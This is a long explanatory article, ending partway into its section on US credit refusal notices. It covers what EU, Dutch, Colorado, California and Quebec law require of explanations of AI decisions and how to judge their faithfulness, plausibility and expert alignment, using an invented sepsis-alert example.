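# Legal explanation requirements for AI decisions and how to judge whether an explanation is adequate

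## What an explanation of an AI decision is, and the standards it can miss

An explanation of an AI decision is a statement of why an AI system produced a particular output, or why someone made a decision based on that output. Lenders send explanations to applicants they reject, hospital software shows them to doctors beside a risk warning, and regulators ask for them when they inspect a system. The law requires an explanation in some of these settings.

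A statement can count as an explanation and still be a bad one. In *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021) define an explanation as the evidence, support or reasoning related to a system's output or process. They deliberately leave quality out of this definition. Two separate requirements are that the intended reader understands the explanation and that it correctly reflects how the system reached its output. They also distinguish the accuracy of the explanation from the accuracy of the decision, so a model can give a correct warning about a patient and a false explanation for it.

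### From inputs to notice

A refused loan shows the usual steps from data to explanation. The inputs come from the applicant's file and include income, debts and record of past payments. A factor is an input, or a group of related inputs, that an explanation can name as a reason. The model turns the inputs into a score, a single number for the case. In the main example in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026), the score is the predicted probability that the applicant will default, and the lender refuses anyone whose score is above a fixed threshold. In the United States, the lender then sends the refused applicant an adverse action notice, which must state the principal reasons for the refusal.

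People can step in at several points along this path. Somebody chooses the threshold. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) describes a model at the University of Michigan's hospital that scores patients from 0 to 100 for their risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The hospital's operations committee decided that a score of six or more would trigger an alert, within the vendor's recommended range of five to eight. In lending, an officer may review a score before the refusal goes out, and may overrule it. Staff may also choose how to word the reasons. Shanklin and colleagues set human intervention aside and treat the model and its threshold as the whole decision, which simplifies their analysis but won't fit every lender. If an officer refuses an applicant whom the threshold would have let through, even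 an accurate explanation of the score won't explain why the applicant was refused.

### An invented sepsis alert

In this invented case, a hospital uses a model to score each patient from 0 to 100 based on vital signs, laboratory results and the times at which staff ordered tests. A score of 60 or more sends an alert to the ward. One night a patient has a temperature of 38.9°C and a heart rate of 112. At 03:10 a nurse orders an urgent blood test. The patient's score is 74, so the ward receives an alert.

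An engineer then reruns the model on altered copies of the record. With a normal temperature and heart rate, the score is still 74. With the fever left in and the time of the blood test order moved to 06:00, when the ward takes its routine samples, the score drops to 31. Changing the day of admission doesn't change the score. So the alert actually depends on what time someone ordered the blood test.

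This kind of fault is realistic. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, studied 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals. For 118 of 174 laboratory tests, data about when staff had ordered the test predicted three-year survival more accurately than the result did. Timing is predictive because it can reflect staff concern about a patient. Hospitals collect most samples in the early morning, before the ward round, but as *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine* (2024) points out, a patient with worrying symptoms may get a test at another time.

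The Michigan model may have had a related weakness. Kamran and colleagues measured how well it ranked patients with sepsis above patients without, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Across 77,582 hospitalisations, it scored 0.87 when they counted every prediction up to discharge, but 0.62 when they counted only those made before the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis. The score fell to 0.47 when they also excluded predictions made after staff had ordered antibiotics, fluids, blood cultures or a lactate test. Mirugwe (2026) concludes in *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* that the model "had learned clinician suspicion, not physiology". The figures are consistent with that conclusion but don't quite prove it, since earlier predictions are also based on less data.

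They also concern an older version of the model, which the vendor replaced in November 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026) reports values between 0.82 and 0.92 for the new version at four US health systems, along with a high burden of alerts. The new version's inputs still include medication, procedures and nursing assessments, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026), so staff's own suspicions can still affect the score.

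### The forms an explanation takes

A feature attribution gives each factor a number for its contribution to the score. These numbers are meaningful only relative to the reference case they are measured from. For example, the reference case could be a patient with normal vital signs and a test ordered at 06:00, whose score is 31. The invented alert's score is 43 points higher, and a correct attribution would assign all 43 points to the hour of the order and none to the fever.

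Many recipients never see such numbers and get only a short list of reasons, often the few factors with the largest contributions. An entry such as "time of blood test" could mean that the score would fall without this factor, or that this factor alone is enough to keep the score high. Shanklin and colleagues observe that the form of the list doesn't show the reader which meaning is intended.

A counterfactual explanation describes which changes to the input would have led to a different decision. For example, there would have been no alert if staff had ordered the test at 06:00. Such an explanation can be true but reveal little about how the model works, which is one reason companies with trade secrets may like it.

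A self-explanation is a language model's written account of its own answer, including any reasoning it displays while producing it. If the hospital had given the patient's chart to a language model and asked for a risk rating with reasons, the paragraph it wrote in response would be a self-explanation.

Finally, some models are simple enough for a person to read directly. A short decision tree is its own explanation, and so is a regression that multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results. A post hoc explanation comes from a separate method applied after the model is built. Such methods often need no access to the model's internal workings, because they only feed it inputs and record the outputs. A simple model helps only people who are allowed to read it. The older Michigan sepsis model, for example, was a regression of this kind, but it was proprietary.

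### Faithfulness, plausibility, expert alignment and adequacy

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. Most later work builds on this distinction. They describe a system in which a second component, trained on human-written explanations, writes a text about the model's decision. This training rewards text that resembles a human explanation but does not ensure that the text is true of the model.

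"True reasoning process" is ambiguous, and researchers distinguish two kinds of faithfulness to it. Behavioural faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation's claims agree with how the model's output changes when its inputs change. The engineer's reruns tested this. Internal faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches the computation inside the model. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) calls this explanatory faithfulness and gives a formal version. At each layer *i*, the intermediate values *s*ᵢ that the explanation specifies should closely match the values *x*ᵢ that the model computes, for inputs from a stated range of data.

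An explanation can meet the behavioural standard but fail the internal one. Two sepsis models could produce matching scores for every patient, even though one looks up the hour of the order in a table and the other works out how unusual the order is for that ward, then converts the result into a score. The explanation "the model looks up the hour in a table" would predict both models' outputs but describe only the first model's internal process. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) make the same point more generally in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, where they argue that a description of what a model does leaves open how the model does it.

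Researchers disagree about whether the behavioural standard counts as faithfulness. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, argue that tests which look only at outputs check whether a language model is self-consistent. They think a real test would resemble a lie detector, picking up internal signs that are hard to suppress. The reply in *The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024) is that if changing an input changes the output, the test has shown that the model's reasoning depends on that input.

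The reply seems right for a notice that names factors, because naming them amounts roughly to claiming that the decision depended on them. The reply is weaker for a self-explanation that recounts a sequence of steps. According to *State over Tokens* (2025), a language model's written reasoning may describe a valid way to reach the answer that differs from how the model computed it, and may omit factors that influenced the result. Testing inputs and outputs can reveal an omitted factor but can't confirm the steps. No method observes a model's reasoning directly, so every test of faithfulness is indirect and relies on its own assumptions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still calls faithfulness an open validation problem.

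A further standard is expert alignment, which *T-FIX* (Havaldar, You and colleagues, 2025) defines as the degree to which an explanation's claims reflect the concepts, evidence and patterns of inference that experts in the field consider relevant to the task. The paper gives two explanations of a correct sepsis prediction as an example. One cites the patient's age of 37 and visible distress, which clinicians would not prioritise. The other cites a temperature of 102°F, a raised heart rate and a positive result on SIRS, a standard checklist for inflammation throughout the body. A layperson might find both convincing, so expert alignment needs to be distinguished from plausibility.

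Faithfully explaining a good model does not necessarily give experts what they look for, as Oh and Jin (2026) show in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*. Checking reliability compares the model's predictions with what happens in the world, and checking faithfulness compares the explanation with the model. Neither check examines how the phenomenon itself works, so even perfect results on both would leave a gap between explaining the model and explaining the phenomenon. A flawless explanation of the invented alert would describe when staff order blood tests, and making it more precise would not make it explain infection.

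An explanation is adequate if it serves the purpose that the recipient or the law has for it, which may require several of these properties at once. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026) would judge adequacy by the user's own ways of reasoning. They interviewed ten people about how they spot fake product reviews, had a language model write explanations around the cues those people mentioned, and asked 166 participants to compare the results with a display that highlighted influential words. Participants rated the written explanations higher for understandability, satisfaction, trust, persuasiveness and support for decisions. But readers who cannot inspect the model cannot judge whether an explanation describes it accurately. In the sepsis case, an explanation that cited the fever would probably win such a comparison easily.

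### Four explanations of one alert

An explanation of the invented alert can be faithful or unfaithful, and in either case it can be expert-aligned or not. "Faithful" here means behaviourally faithful, as the engineer's reruns would show.

| | Expert-aligned | Not expert-aligned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Faithful | "The score is high because staff ordered a blood test at 03:10, outside the routine round. An order at that hour often means that someone is worried about the patient. Temperature and heart rate did not affect the score." | "The score is high because the hour of the latest blood-test order is 3." |
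| Unfaithful | "The score is high because the patient has a temperature of 38.9°C and a heart rate of 112, which suggest an inflammatory response to infection." | "The score is high because the patient came in on a Tuesday." |

The explanation that cites fever and heart rate is the most dangerous. Both readings are true of the patient, so a doctor who confirms them in the chart concludes that the model uses them. The harm may come with the next patient, who has the same fever and a blood test ordered at 06:00. The score is 31, so no alert goes off, and a doctor who believes that the system checks for fever is reassured. Jacovi and Goldberg discussed a similar danger, in which a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and trusts the explanation that comes with it. They wrote that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case.

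The bare statement about the hour is true and would be useful to an engineer looking for faults, but it looks like nonsense to a doctor on the ward. The doctor may dismiss the alert, although this patient has a fever and may well have sepsis. Or someone may look for a biological reason why three o'clock matters. *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine* recounts that researchers once attributed daily swings in the blood glucose of critically ill patients to the body clock. Later work traced the pattern at least partly to more frequent sampling of sicker patients.

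Even the explanation that is both faithful and expert-aligned can do harm. A doctor would take a colleague's worry seriously as evidence, but here may count it twice, once when the nurse expresses it and again when it appears in the explanation of the alert. The explanation also can't improve the alert system, which has little to offer a patient nobody is worried about yet.

The remark about Tuesday probably won't mislead anyone at the bedside, but it could waste a developer's time if they remove the day of admission from the inputs and leave the real fault unfixed.

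### Who receives the explanation

*The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* (2025) divides the audience for explanations into five classes: users, developers, affected parties, deployers and regulators. Developers and deployers can usually query the system themselves. The person affected by the decision, the professional who uses the system, and the regulator or court that reviews it often have to rely on what someone else gives them.

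The affected person wants to know why the outcome occurred and what could change it (*GFGE*, 2026), or wants grounds to contest it. A refused applicant who is told that an unpaid debt counted against her can pay it, or point out that the debt isn't hers. But if the debt didn't affect her score, paying it won't change the outcome.

For a professional, the aim of an explanation is what *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) calls appropriate trust, which includes knowing when to ignore the system. A doctor using a risk-assessment tool would want an overview of the tool at the start and its reasoning about a particular patient at the time of treatment. Expert alignment matters most for the explanation about the patient, because the doctor has to compare it with everything else in the chart.

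A regulator or court asks whether the system meets the rules, and a single well-worded explanation is weak evidence that it does. They need formal records and someone to hold accountable, and *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) notes that these demands can conflict with the simplicity that ordinary users want. The line about the hour might give an auditor enough reason to open an inquiry, even though it is useless on the ward.

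The task is to judge whether a given explanation is adequate, meaning that it does what its particular recipient or the law needs it to do. The law specifies part of that need in advance.

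## What the law asks an explanation to say

Laws differ in what they require an explanation to say. One may require a list of reasons, another an account of how the model worked, and a third little more than a statement that an AI system was used. Useful questions for comparing them are what the explanation must contain, whether it must match the model, whether it must meet a professional standard, and who checks it.

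### The dispute over a right to explanation

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on contract or consent must at least let the person ask for human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) adds a right to ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

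Neither article contains the word "explanation". It appears in recital 71, one of the introductory paragraphs that help interpret the law but aren't binding. In 2016 Goodman and Flaxman wrote that the GDPR would effectively create a right to explanation, and an academic dispute followed.

*Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi, 2017) points out that legislators put explanation in the recital but left it out of the binding safeguards in Article 22. The paper also argues that Articles 13 and 14 use the same phrase as Article 15, "the logic involved", for what an organisation must tell people when it collects their data, before there is any decision to explain. If the phrase means the same thing in Article 15, it covers how the system works in general, not why it rejected a particular person.

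Selbst and Powles replied in *Meaningful information and the right to explanation* (2017) that information is meaningful only if the person can use it, above all to contest a decision. Someone who knows only how a scoring system works in general would struggle to say what went wrong in their own case. The dispute was therefore over whether to interpret Article 15 by its place among similar clauses or by its purpose. The EU's highest court settled it in 2025, in a case about a phone contract.

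### A phone contract for €10 a month

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (Court of Justice, C-203/22, 2025) began when a mobile operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman identified as CK. An automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her not creditworthy enough. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment. The agency went to court and argued that its trade secrets excused it from telling her more.

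The agency lost in October 2019. It had told CK her score and said that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", but the Austrian court held that this didn't let her understand how it had calculated the score. However, the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the agency had done enough, although the agency had supplied nothing further. CK sued again, and the Vienna Administrative Court appointed an expert to work out what the agency had to tell her.

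The expert said that CK should receive the personal data behind each factor, the mathematical formula, the value the formula gave her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also said that the agency should supply a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check whether the explanation was true.

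The information CK received suggested very good credit standing, but the actual profile had led to a refusal. The Vienna court therefore asked the Court of Justice whether information is "meaningful" only if the recipient can verify that the decision was based on it. Without such a check, it reasoned, any company could give out incorrect information and the right would be useless.

In February 2025 the Court of Justice held that Article 15(1)(h) gives a "genuine right to an explanation" of both how the automated mechanism works and its result. The Court reasoned mainly from purpose, as Selbst and Powles had, saying that people can't contest a decision effectively unless they understand the reasons for it. They can demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data to reach the result.

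The word "actually" rules out a generic or invented account, however readable, so the GDPR does require an explanation to match the model. The Court did not specify the kind of match. "Procedure" seems to mean the model's internal workings, but the Court also said that the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. That is a counterfactual explanation, which concerns only the model's behaviour.

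The Court left this for the national judge to decide, and a counterfactual won't always be enough. A single refusal usually has many true counterfactuals, and the company chooses which to report. PPC Land's *Dutch DPA opens consultation on explaining automated decisions to individuals* (2026) describes a Finnish man who asked why a system had refused him a loan. He learned that he would have received it if he had been a woman, or if his mother tongue had been Swedish. The lender could perhaps have told him instead, also truthfully, that a higher income would have changed the result, and he would never have known about the discrimination.

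A bare formula is inadequate for a different reason. Article 12 of the GDPR requires information to be concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible, and the Court of Justice held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets that requirement. A company also cannot excuse itself by arguing that its system is too complicated to explain. The formula, the central item on the expert's list, is therefore not an adequate explanation for CK, but the ruling does not prevent a judge from asking for it as evidence.

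The Court of Justice answered the Vienna court's question about verification much less fully. It dealt with the question together with several others and observed that the right to check one's personal data comes from a different part of Article 15. It also said that if the agency's real result differed from the one it had reported to CK, the agency must explain how the real one arose. The agency has a duty to be accurate, but the Court gave CK no means of testing the explanation herself, so she depends on somebody else to find out whether it is accurate.

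The Court of Justice held that a company that thinks an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give the material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in each case. It also held that EU law rules out an Austrian provision that normally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake. An authority or court that has the formula and the data could compare them with what the company told the applicant. However, the Court of Justice gave them the task of balancing interests, and did not say how to make such a comparison or how large an error would matter.

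The explanation required by the GDPR is for the person affected, who needs plain language. The regulation sets no professional standard for it, so the reasons need not be ones that an experienced credit analyst would find relevant.

### How far Article 22 reaches

The right in Article 15(1)(h) is tied to solely automated decisions. In December 2023, the Court of Justice held in *SCHUFA Holding* (C-634/21) that a credit agency's automated score is itself such a decision if the lender draws strongly on it, even though the lender formally decides. A lender whose staff seriously weigh the score against other evidence may still fall outside the rule.

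Article 22 may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting it as a list of conditions under which solely automated decisions are lawful. Under the proposal, a company could rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision instead. The proposal deals more with when such decisions are allowed than with what an explanation must contain. According to PPC Land, the Dutch government warned that some of the amendments went beyond streamlining and threatened core principles of data protection, and the negotiations were still contested in April 2026. The part of the package that became law in July 2026 deals with the AI Act and did not change Article 22.

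### The Dutch draft guidance

The judgment sets a standard but gives companies few instructions for meeting it. The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, has tried to supply some in draft guidance. It published the draft on 21 April 2026, as Hogan Lovells reported in *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026), and took comments until 26 May. In the CPDP conference programme entry for its May workshop, *The Right to an Explanation in Automated Decision Making*, the authority promised the final text for later in the year. No final version appears to have come out by early December 2026, so the details could still change.

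According to PPC Land, the draft distinguishes between general and specific explanations. A general explanation must always be available, usually before any decision, for instance in a privacy statement. An organisation must give a specific explanation when someone requests access to their data or uses their rights under Article 22. The specific explanation must cover the personal data used as factors, the essential elements of the algorithm, such as weights and intermediate steps, and how the data relates to the outcome. The organisation normally has a month to reply, and can take two more months if the case is complex.

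This arrangement partly satisfies both sides of the old dispute. Wachter and colleagues thought the law required roughly the general explanation but not the specific one. The arrangement is in some tension with the judgment, because the authority wants intermediate steps and the Court of Justice rejected a description of every step. An organisation therefore has to choose which steps to describe, and a poor choice can make an explanation inadequate even if every sentence in it is true.

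The draft also places models on a scale. "Insightful" models are at one end, such as small decision trees, small regressions and systems with a few rules. The authority's example predicts the price of a house in Groningen:

price = €100,000 + €5,000 × floor area in square metres

The model prices an 80-square-metre house at €500,000 and adds €5,000 for each further square metre. It is easy to explain because the output changes in proportion to the input, always moves in the same direction, and depends on few interacting factors.

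Larger versions of the same models and some machine learning systems fall in the middle. An organisation may be able to make these partly transparent with counterfactuals, or with feature attributions from tools such as SHAP and LIME. The authority is cautious about both. It cites an interdisciplinary study which found that no available technique yet explains a decision completely enough for the person to check it, so organisations may have to add information.

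"Opaque" models, at the far end of the range, have many factors whose effects are neither proportionate nor consistent in direction. The authority thinks no current technique gives a sufficient explanation of these models, so an organisation must work out whether it can meet its duties before it deploys one. Asking a language model to explain itself doesn't count as an explanation either.

This is the strictest position of the rules here, because it makes the choice of model itself a legal question. Its practical effect depends on where the draft draws the line between the middle of the scale and opaque models. Many ordinary credit models combine dozens of factors whose effects are neither proportionate nor consistent in direction, and lenders routinely explain them with SHAP. The draft would forbid much current practice if those models count as opaque, but would mainly require better supporting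 text if they fall in the middle.

Much of the authority's practical advice is about wording. It cites an Amsterdam court that found words such as "may" and "possibly" too unclear. In one example, a bad explanation tells an applicant that he "scored high on FEAT_1_V.0.1". The better version says that the lender rejected the application and that the amount requested had the most impact. This is much easier to understand and contest. But if the amount requested didn't have the most impact, the better version is false, and more convincing than the first.

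### Articles 13, 14 and 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, treats explanation as part of product regulation. Its heaviest duties concern "high-risk" systems. These include systems for the uses listed in Annex III, such as assessing creditworthiness or selecting job applicants, and AI in products already regulated under the safety laws listed in Annex I. The Act distinguishes the provider, who develops a system, from the deployer, who uses it.

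Suppose a bank buys a credit-scoring system. Under *Article 13*, which the website RGPD reproduces, the vendor must make the system transparent enough for the bank to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The vendor must also supply instructions with "concise, complete, correct and clear information". The word "correct" expressly requires accuracy, but it applies to the instructions, which go to the bank. The instructions must describe the system's ability to produce information that helps explain its output, but only "where applicable". A vendor whose system lacks this ability could therefore comply by leaving the item out, provided that the bank can still interpret the score.

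Article 14 requires the vendor to design the system so that the bank staff overseeing it can understand its limits, stay alert to the tendency to trust it too much, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override it. This requirement comes closest to a professional standard, because it depends on whether a competent person can oversee the system. But it doesn't specify what evidence a loan officer should expect to see, and it would be hard to fail an explanation merely for citing factors that no specialist would use.

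*Article 86* is the only provision of the EU AI Act that gives the refused applicant a right to an explanation. She can ask the bank for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 doesn't require the decision to be solely automated, so it also covers decisions a loan officer makes based on a score. The right applies only where EU law doesn't already provide it. It excludes the critical infrastructure category in Annex III and systems that are high-risk only under Annex I, so it probably wouldn't cover a hospital sepsis alert regulated as a medical device.

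Article 86 does not expressly require the explanation to match the model. The consumer organisation BEUC argues that GDPR case law should fill this gap. In *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), it notes that the Court of Justice interpreted the word "meaningful", which Article 86 also uses, according to the purpose of the right. On this view, an explanation must tell consumers enough to recognise a breach of the Act, such as missing human oversight, and to complain about it. BEUC wants guidelines to confirm this and deployers to provide explanations without waiting for a request.

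The argument from purpose is strong, since a false explanation would be useless for making a complaint, but the argument from wording is weaker. The GDPR refers to "the logic involved", and the Court relied on those words when it referred to the procedure actually applied. Article 86 refers instead to the role of the system and the main elements of the decision. A bank could describe both truthfully ("the score was one of two grounds for refusal, and the other was your income") while revealing almost nothing about how the model reached the score.

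Providers of most Annex III systems assess their own compliance before selling them, and national market surveillance authorities can investigate afterwards. Not all of those authorities are in place. When the new timetable came out in the summer of 2026, only a few countries had named their contact points, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026).

### Whether Article 86 already applies

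The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. A few days earlier, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, mainly because the technical standards were late. They now apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 and to products under Annex I from 2 August 2028.

The postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which include Articles 13 and 14. Article 86 is in Chapter IX. The new regulation neither amends Article 86 nor changes its application date, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026.

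But the right exists only against the deployer of "a high-risk AI system listed in Annex III", and Article 6, which makes Annex III systems high-risk, has been postponed. Someone who was refused a loan in November 2026 could cite an article that is in force but depends on the term "high-risk", which has no legal effect yet. She might argue that Annex III identifies the systems well enough by itself.

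That reply conflicts with the transitional rule in Article 111(2), which the European Parliament and Council also amended. For high-risk systems already on the market when Chapter III starts to apply, the whole Act binds operators, including deployers, only if the system's design changes significantly after that date. On this wording, a bank that adopts a scoring system in 2026 has no duty under Article 86 to explain its decisions now, and would have none after December 2027 until the design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline of 2 August 2030.

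A court might read the transitional rule more narrowly, because the recital that explains it is about giving providers enough time, and a deployer doesn't need new technical standards to write to an applicant. But the operative text contains no such limit. The best reading is that Article 86 was not postponed along with the high-risk duties, but applies to almost nothing until those duties take effect. In the meantime, an applicant in the EU is better off relying on the GDPR.

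### Turning the AI Act into a ranking of methods

A developer can't build software to produce "clear and meaningful" explanations without deciding what that requires. In *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026) propose translating the requirement into seven properties, and they assess ten post hoc methods against them. The properties fall into three groups. Faithfulness covers having no false positives (every factor named really matters), having no false negatives (no factor that matters is missing) and giving the full rationale. Robustness covers giving similar explanations for similar cases and resisting manipulation. Complexity covers naming few factors and giving detail.

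One of the authors, a legal expert, then read the Act and decided which properties each provision requires. A mandatory property has a weight of 1, a preferable one 0.75 and a partial one 0.5. For Article 86, they treat four properties as mandatory: no false positives, no false negatives, stability and a small number of factors. They treat resistance to manipulation as partial and don't require completeness.

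They scored every method from 1 to 5 on every property. ChatGPT wrote the first estimates, and the authors then changed all of them after going through the literature. Within each group of properties, the result is a weighted average:

*w* = (λ₁*x*₁ + λ₂*x*₂ + …) / (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)

Here λ is the legal weight of a property and *x* is the method's score on it, divided by 5. The final score is the plain average of *w* over the three groups. For Article 86, SHAP ranks first with 0.80, the average of 1.0 for faithfulness, 0.8 for robustness and 0.6 for complexity. Anchors, which explains a decision with a short if-then rule, is second at 0.68. RuleSHAP, which uses SHAP to build sets of rules, is third at 0.67.

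The arithmetic is transparent enough to check, but it lets a method rank highly without a mandatory property. The translation makes stability mandatory for Article 86, yet Anchors comes second with a stability score of 1 out of 5, which is defined as not having the property at all. Its perfect score for brevity compensates. Legal requirements don't normally allow this kind of trade-off, so a lender can't make up for a missing reason by making its notice easier to read.

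The ranking also depends heavily on which properties are included. Without the requirement to name few factors, Anchors ranks seventh on the published scores among the nine methods eligible for Article 86. Sovrano and colleagues found that the ranking stayed the same when they moved the legal weights up or down by as much as 0.2, but they never removed a property. It is uncertain which properties belong, because Article 86 doesn't mention stability, manipulation or the number of factors. Its word "clear" gives some support for a short list. Its phrase "main elements" arguably conflicts with the ban on false negatives, because an explanation limited to the main elements will leave out minor factors that did matter.

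The translation omits part of Article 86. The applicant has a right to know the system's role in the decision-making procedure, such as whether an officer could overrule the score and whether anyone looked at it. None of the ten methods can provide this information, because they examine only the model.

The paper warns that its scores don't prove legal compliance and are meant to help choose promising methods. Even for that purpose, a high score reflects a method's general reputation, so a refused applicant can't use it to tell whether the explanation in her letter is true. For example, SHAP's top marks for faithfulness are for exact calculations, and the paper notes that faster approximations can be less faithful.

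### Colorado, California and Quebec

North American legislators have mostly listed what an explanation must contain. Colorado's SB 24-205 of 2024 would have required a deployer to tell anyone who received an adverse decision the principal reasons for it, including how and to what degree the AI system contributed, and the type and source of the data. The person could have corrected wrong data and appealed, with human review where feasible. Only the attorney general could have enforced the law. Colorado postponed these duties before they took effect and returned to the subject in 2026 with SB 26-189, for which there are draft rules. Anyone assessing a Colorado notice should work from that later law, but the 2024 text is still a useful comparison because it required the deployer to state the degree of the system's contribution, which is more precise than the "role" in Article 86.

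California's privacy agency completed its regulations on automated decisions in 2025, and businesses must comply from 1 January 2027. The regulations cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human judgment in significant decisions about matters such as lending, housing, employment and health care. On request, a business must explain in plain language why it used the technology, how the technology processed the person's information to produce an output, and how the business used that output. The business may leave out trade secrets and details that would help fraudsters. Unlike European law as interpreted by the Court of Justice, the regulations don't require a business that relies on a trade secret to show the material to an authority or court.

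Since September 2023, Quebec's private-sector privacy law has required businesses to explain exclusively automated decisions on request. The business must tell the person which personal information it used and give the reasons, principal factors and parameters "that led to the decision". The person can also have the information corrected and present their case to an employee who can review the decision. "Led to" is causal, so an explanation that names a factor the model didn't use would be wrong under the law's wording. The provincial privacy commission oversees compliance, but the law doesn't give it a test for identifying such an explanation.

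US lenders must also follow an older and more specific set of rules on the reasons they give for refusing credit.

### Why accuracy goes untested

Several of these rules explicitly or implicitly require a true account of the model, but none specifies how to verify that an account is true. Legislators have seldom said why, but four considerations plausibly explain the omission.

One reason the law sets no test for explanations is that it tries to stay neutral between technologies. The GDPR aims to apply equally to whatever systems companies use, and the Court of Justice read "logic" broadly enough to cover many kinds of processing. A statute that fixed a maximum error for feature attributions might make no sense for a decision tree, and could be out of date within a few years. The AI Act leaves such details to technical standards, which are late. Neutrality is a good reason to keep any particular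 metric out of a statute, but the law could still require a test, because rerunning a system on altered inputs and comparing the results with the explanation works for almost any technology.

Complete accuracy conflicts with readability in a single document, because an explanation that a layperson can follow has to leave things out. A legislator who demanded complete accuracy could end up with the formula that the Court of Justice rejected. A company can largely avoid this problem by writing a short explanation for the applicant and keeping a full record for the authority, which can then check one against the other.

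Companies are reluctant to allow that check because they want to protect their trade secrets. Since *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, they can't cite secrecy in the EU to withhold the material from an authority or court. The amended AI Act goes further for some systems, mainly those built on a general-purpose model from the same company and those embedded in very large online platforms. The EU's AI Office supervises these systems and can order access to them, appoint outside experts, and fine a company for giving it incorrect or misleading information. These powers show that a legislature can provide for inspection without making anyone's source code public.

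The remaining worry is that some applicants who know exactly how a model works may game it by changing their data without changing the risk they pose. The concern is weaker where a factor is a real cause of risk, since someone who pays off a debt to improve her score has also become a safer borrower. According to PPC Land, the Dutch authority accepts a concrete and demonstrable risk of manipulation as grounds for limiting an explanation, but never for refusing one. The organisation must still explain as much as it can, disclose that it has withheld something and why, and tell the person how to complain.

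Secrecy and the risk of gaming are both reasons to tell the applicant less, but they make it more important for the regulator to have a test, because an applicant who is told less is less able to catch a false explanation. Most checks now begin with a complaint, and many people don't know enough to make one. In a survey of 1,480 Dutch residents that the authority published in April 2026, nearly two in five didn't know they could ask for human intervention in an automated decision.

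### The rules compared

| Rule | What must the explanation contain? | Must it match the model? | Professional standard? | Who checks? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | The procedure and principles applied to the person's data, in a concise and intelligible form | Yes: those "actually applied" | No | Data protection authorities and courts, with no set test |
| Dutch draft guidance | A general explanation, plus a specific one with the data used, weights, main steps and link to the outcome | Yes, and no current technique is sufficient for opaque models | No | The Dutch authority and courts |
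| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 (Annex III systems: from 2 December 2027) | Instructions for the deployer, and a design that lets staff interpret and override the output | The instructions must be "correct" | Partly: overseers must be able to interpret the output correctly | Mostly the provider itself, then market surveillance authorities |
| AI Act, Article 86 (formally since 2 August 2026, with little practical effect before December 2027) | The system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision | Not expressly | No | Market surveillance authorities, usually after a complaint |
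| Colorado, 2024 text (before SB 26-189) | Principal reasons, the system's contribution, and the type and source of data | By implication | No | Attorney general |
| California (from 1 January 2027) | Purpose, how the system processed the person's data, and how the business used the output | By implication, with exceptions for trade secrets and security | No | Privacy agency and attorney general |
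| Quebec | Data used, reasons, and principal factors and parameters | Yes: those that "led to" the decision | No | Provincial privacy commission |

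## What the reasons for a refused loan claim about the model

US lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since 1976, when Congress amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The act prohibits credit discrimination on grounds such as race, sex, age and national origin, and the federal rules that implement it are called Regulation B. A refused applicant receives an adverse action notice with either the reasons or instructions for requesting them. A reason may be only a few words long, such as "high credit utilisation", which means the applicant is using a large share of their available credit.

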